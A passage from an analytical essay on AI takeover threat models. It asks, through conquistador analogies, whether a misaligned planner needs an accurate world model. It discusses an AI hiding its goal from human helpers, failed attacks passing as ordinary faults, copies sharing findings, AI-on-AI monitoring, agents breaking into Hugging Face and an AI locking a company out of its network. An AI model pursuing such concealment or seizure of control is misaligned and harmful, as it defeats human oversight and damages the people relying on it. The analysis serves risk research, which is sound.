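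Version C is therefore too strong if it requires coherence inside the agent, because an agent that is incoherent on its own can be coherent together with its notes. But notes help only with facts the agent thinks to write down, so an incoherent agent is still at a disadvantage. We can't tell from the human record how large that disadvantage is, because the record contains many people who succeeded with false beliefs but few known cases of people who reached distant goals while contradicting themselves from one day to the next.

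### Knowledge from practice and from text

People inherit practices that work, often without knowing why, as the British navy did with lemon juice. A language model learns mainly from what people wrote, so it gets their theories without inheriting the practices. Someone who knew about scurvy only from Victorian books might well have packed limes, which prevent it less effectively than lemons.

Sailors never write down much of what they know about wind, which fits LeCun's complaint that language models are poor at handling physical signals. The gap is smaller for work on a computer. Software is text, so an agent can read the program it has to understand and run it to check. Unlike any conqueror, it can also draw on the written experience of thousands of trades.

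The effect on version B depends on the plan. If every route to the goal requires delicate physical work, a system trained on text is more likely to be wrong at a bottleneck. If some route needs only computers, or people the system can pay to do the physical work, the system may know more about the bottlenecks than Cortés did.

### Accuracy borrowed from other people

Cortés needed accurate knowledge of Mexican warfare, and the Tlaxcalans supplied it. An AI planner might find similar help. Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology* includes access to every interface available to a person working remotely, including the internet. Such an AI could consult experts and hire contractors. Kokotajlo suggested that a takeover might begin as a conflict between groups of people, in which the winning side takes advice from AI systems that end up in charge.

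The Tlaxcalans helped Cortés because they wanted the Aztecs beaten, but few people want an AI system to rule them. A system with that goal would have to hide it from most of its helpers, who could then correct its mistakes about their own part of the work but not about the plan as a whole. People who use AI systems also have reason to watch for trouble. Edelman compares using a misaligned system to employing a very misaligned person, since the employer bears much of the risk. He is unsure how much of the harm would fall on everyone else, as it does with carbon emissions.

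An agent inside a firm can use accurate information that others keep without persuading anyone to support its goals, as the agents in Anthropic's shop did when they used its stock records. A system with a harmful plan would see the same figures. Version B therefore applies to the whole operation and not necessarily to the planner's own model. Someone has to be right about each bottleneck step, and the planner has to know whose information to trust.

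### Opponents who learn

Nothing Columbus did could change the width of the Atlantic, but people who discover a plan against them can change their defences. A planner's accurate model of a bottleneck can therefore become wrong within days, which makes version B harder to satisfy.

Kokotajlo gives Japan as an example of a well-informed target. When American warships came to force Japan to open its ports in 1853, the Japanese government already knew about the expedition from the Dutch. Japan stayed independent and modernised. He doubts that this knowledge was the main reason, but thinks it helped.

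Opponents can also have poor models. Atahualpa badly misjudged the 168 Spaniards he faced, so Pizarro's model only had to be less wrong than Atahualpa's. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak writes that a player with a significant intelligence advantage could predict its opponent's strategy and use moves the opponent didn't know about. That is hard to reconcile with his doubts in 2022 about elaborate strategies. He thinks defenders can often keep an advantage if they have more computing power than attackers and use it wisely. He also wants AI systems to monitor one another. This would work as long as misalignment stays bounded, because a monitor would not share a secret goal with the system it monitored.

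Defenders also have to respond to early warnings. Edelman expects decision-makers to act once misaligned systems have hurt people or cost businesses money. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion of the essay predicted that each failure would change only a few minds, and pointed out that many people still reject the evidence for climate change. The Incas adopted Spanish technology only after Pizarro had captured their emperor.

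### Second chances

Albuquerque lost Goa and came back with a stronger fleet, but an AI system that tries something harmful and fails may not get a second attempt, because its developer can retrain it or shut it down. If it does get one, it will start with the same false beliefs unless it kept notes or its developer trained it on the failure. However, a failed attempt by an AI system is easier to mistake for an ordinary fault than an attack by a fleet, so people might let the system carry on.

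Practice is also hard to get. AI systems that learn by trial and error need to succeed sometimes to learn what works. Barak and Edelman point out that if every step might lead to a dead end, useful feedback becomes exponentially rarer as plans get longer. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 gets through fifty steps. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could go back to an earlier position and try another move, which a planner can't do in the real world.

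An agent that can't practise in the world may have to practise in a simulation, where it could learn the wrong lesson if the simulation is wrong at a bottleneck. This is a good argument for version B. But Cortés couldn't rehearse the conquest of Mexico either. He relied on what he and others had learned in smaller campaigns, and an AI system might use what it learned from tasks that take hours or days.

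An agent can also start with a less accurate model if it can find the errors before they do serious damage. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says that people often go from making good predictions to having a world model, and asks whether AI systems have done so yet.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a 2026 test of a related skill in his newsletter. The agent gets a sample of an unknown material, one heating experiment, and a simulator of heat flow that may be wrong, for instance because it leaves out a glued joint in the real sample. The agent can design four more experiments, then has to report the material's properties with margins of error. When the simulator omitted some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. So the strongest systems can already work around some faulty models,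 at least when they can run safe experiments first.

### Many copies with the same mistake

A developer can run thousands of copies of an AI system at once. If each attempt at a plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, 1,000 attempts have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is a problem for versions A and C in the looser sense, that success without such a model is very unlikely, because success may be very unlikely for each copy but quite likely for at least one of them.

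But copies share a model, so their attempts aren't independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model is wrong at a bottleneck, in which case every copy fails. If the model is right, each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success. A single attempt still has a 1 in 1,000 chance overall, but 1,000 attempts now have only about a 10% chance of producing a success. Running more copies can make up for bad luck, but not for a shared false belief at a bottleneck. Version B therefore holds up better than A or C.

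The copies may not be identical in practice, because chance affects what each one does and they may see different information. They can also share what they find, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face exchanged messages. But the first failed attempt may alert the defenders and make all later attempts harder.

### Harm without conquest

Taking over the world would require success at a great many steps, but a system can do serious harm with far fewer. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree. Barak guesses in his 2026 essay that if AI turns out badly, it will be because of a "hot mess" of many causes rather than a single event. He also warns that systems with bounded misalignment could do extreme harm in high-stakes work, such as developing new AI systems. His essay with Edelman doesn't count against any of this,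 because it was only about takeover.

The claim that a dangerous planner needs an accurate model is about planners that pursue an outcome people would resist, so accidents are not evidence against it. A system that deletes a hospital's records by mistake, for example, was not trying to delete them. Failed plans are evidence against the claim, however, and de Soto's shows how much harm they can do.

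Similarly, an AI system might try to take permanent control of a company's network by locking everyone else out, without knowing that the company can rebuild the network from backups. The plan will fail, but the company may lose weeks of work first. The system can do that damage even if it is wrong about everything that happens after the lockout, but it has to be right about how to get in and lock the machines, so version B applies to those steps.
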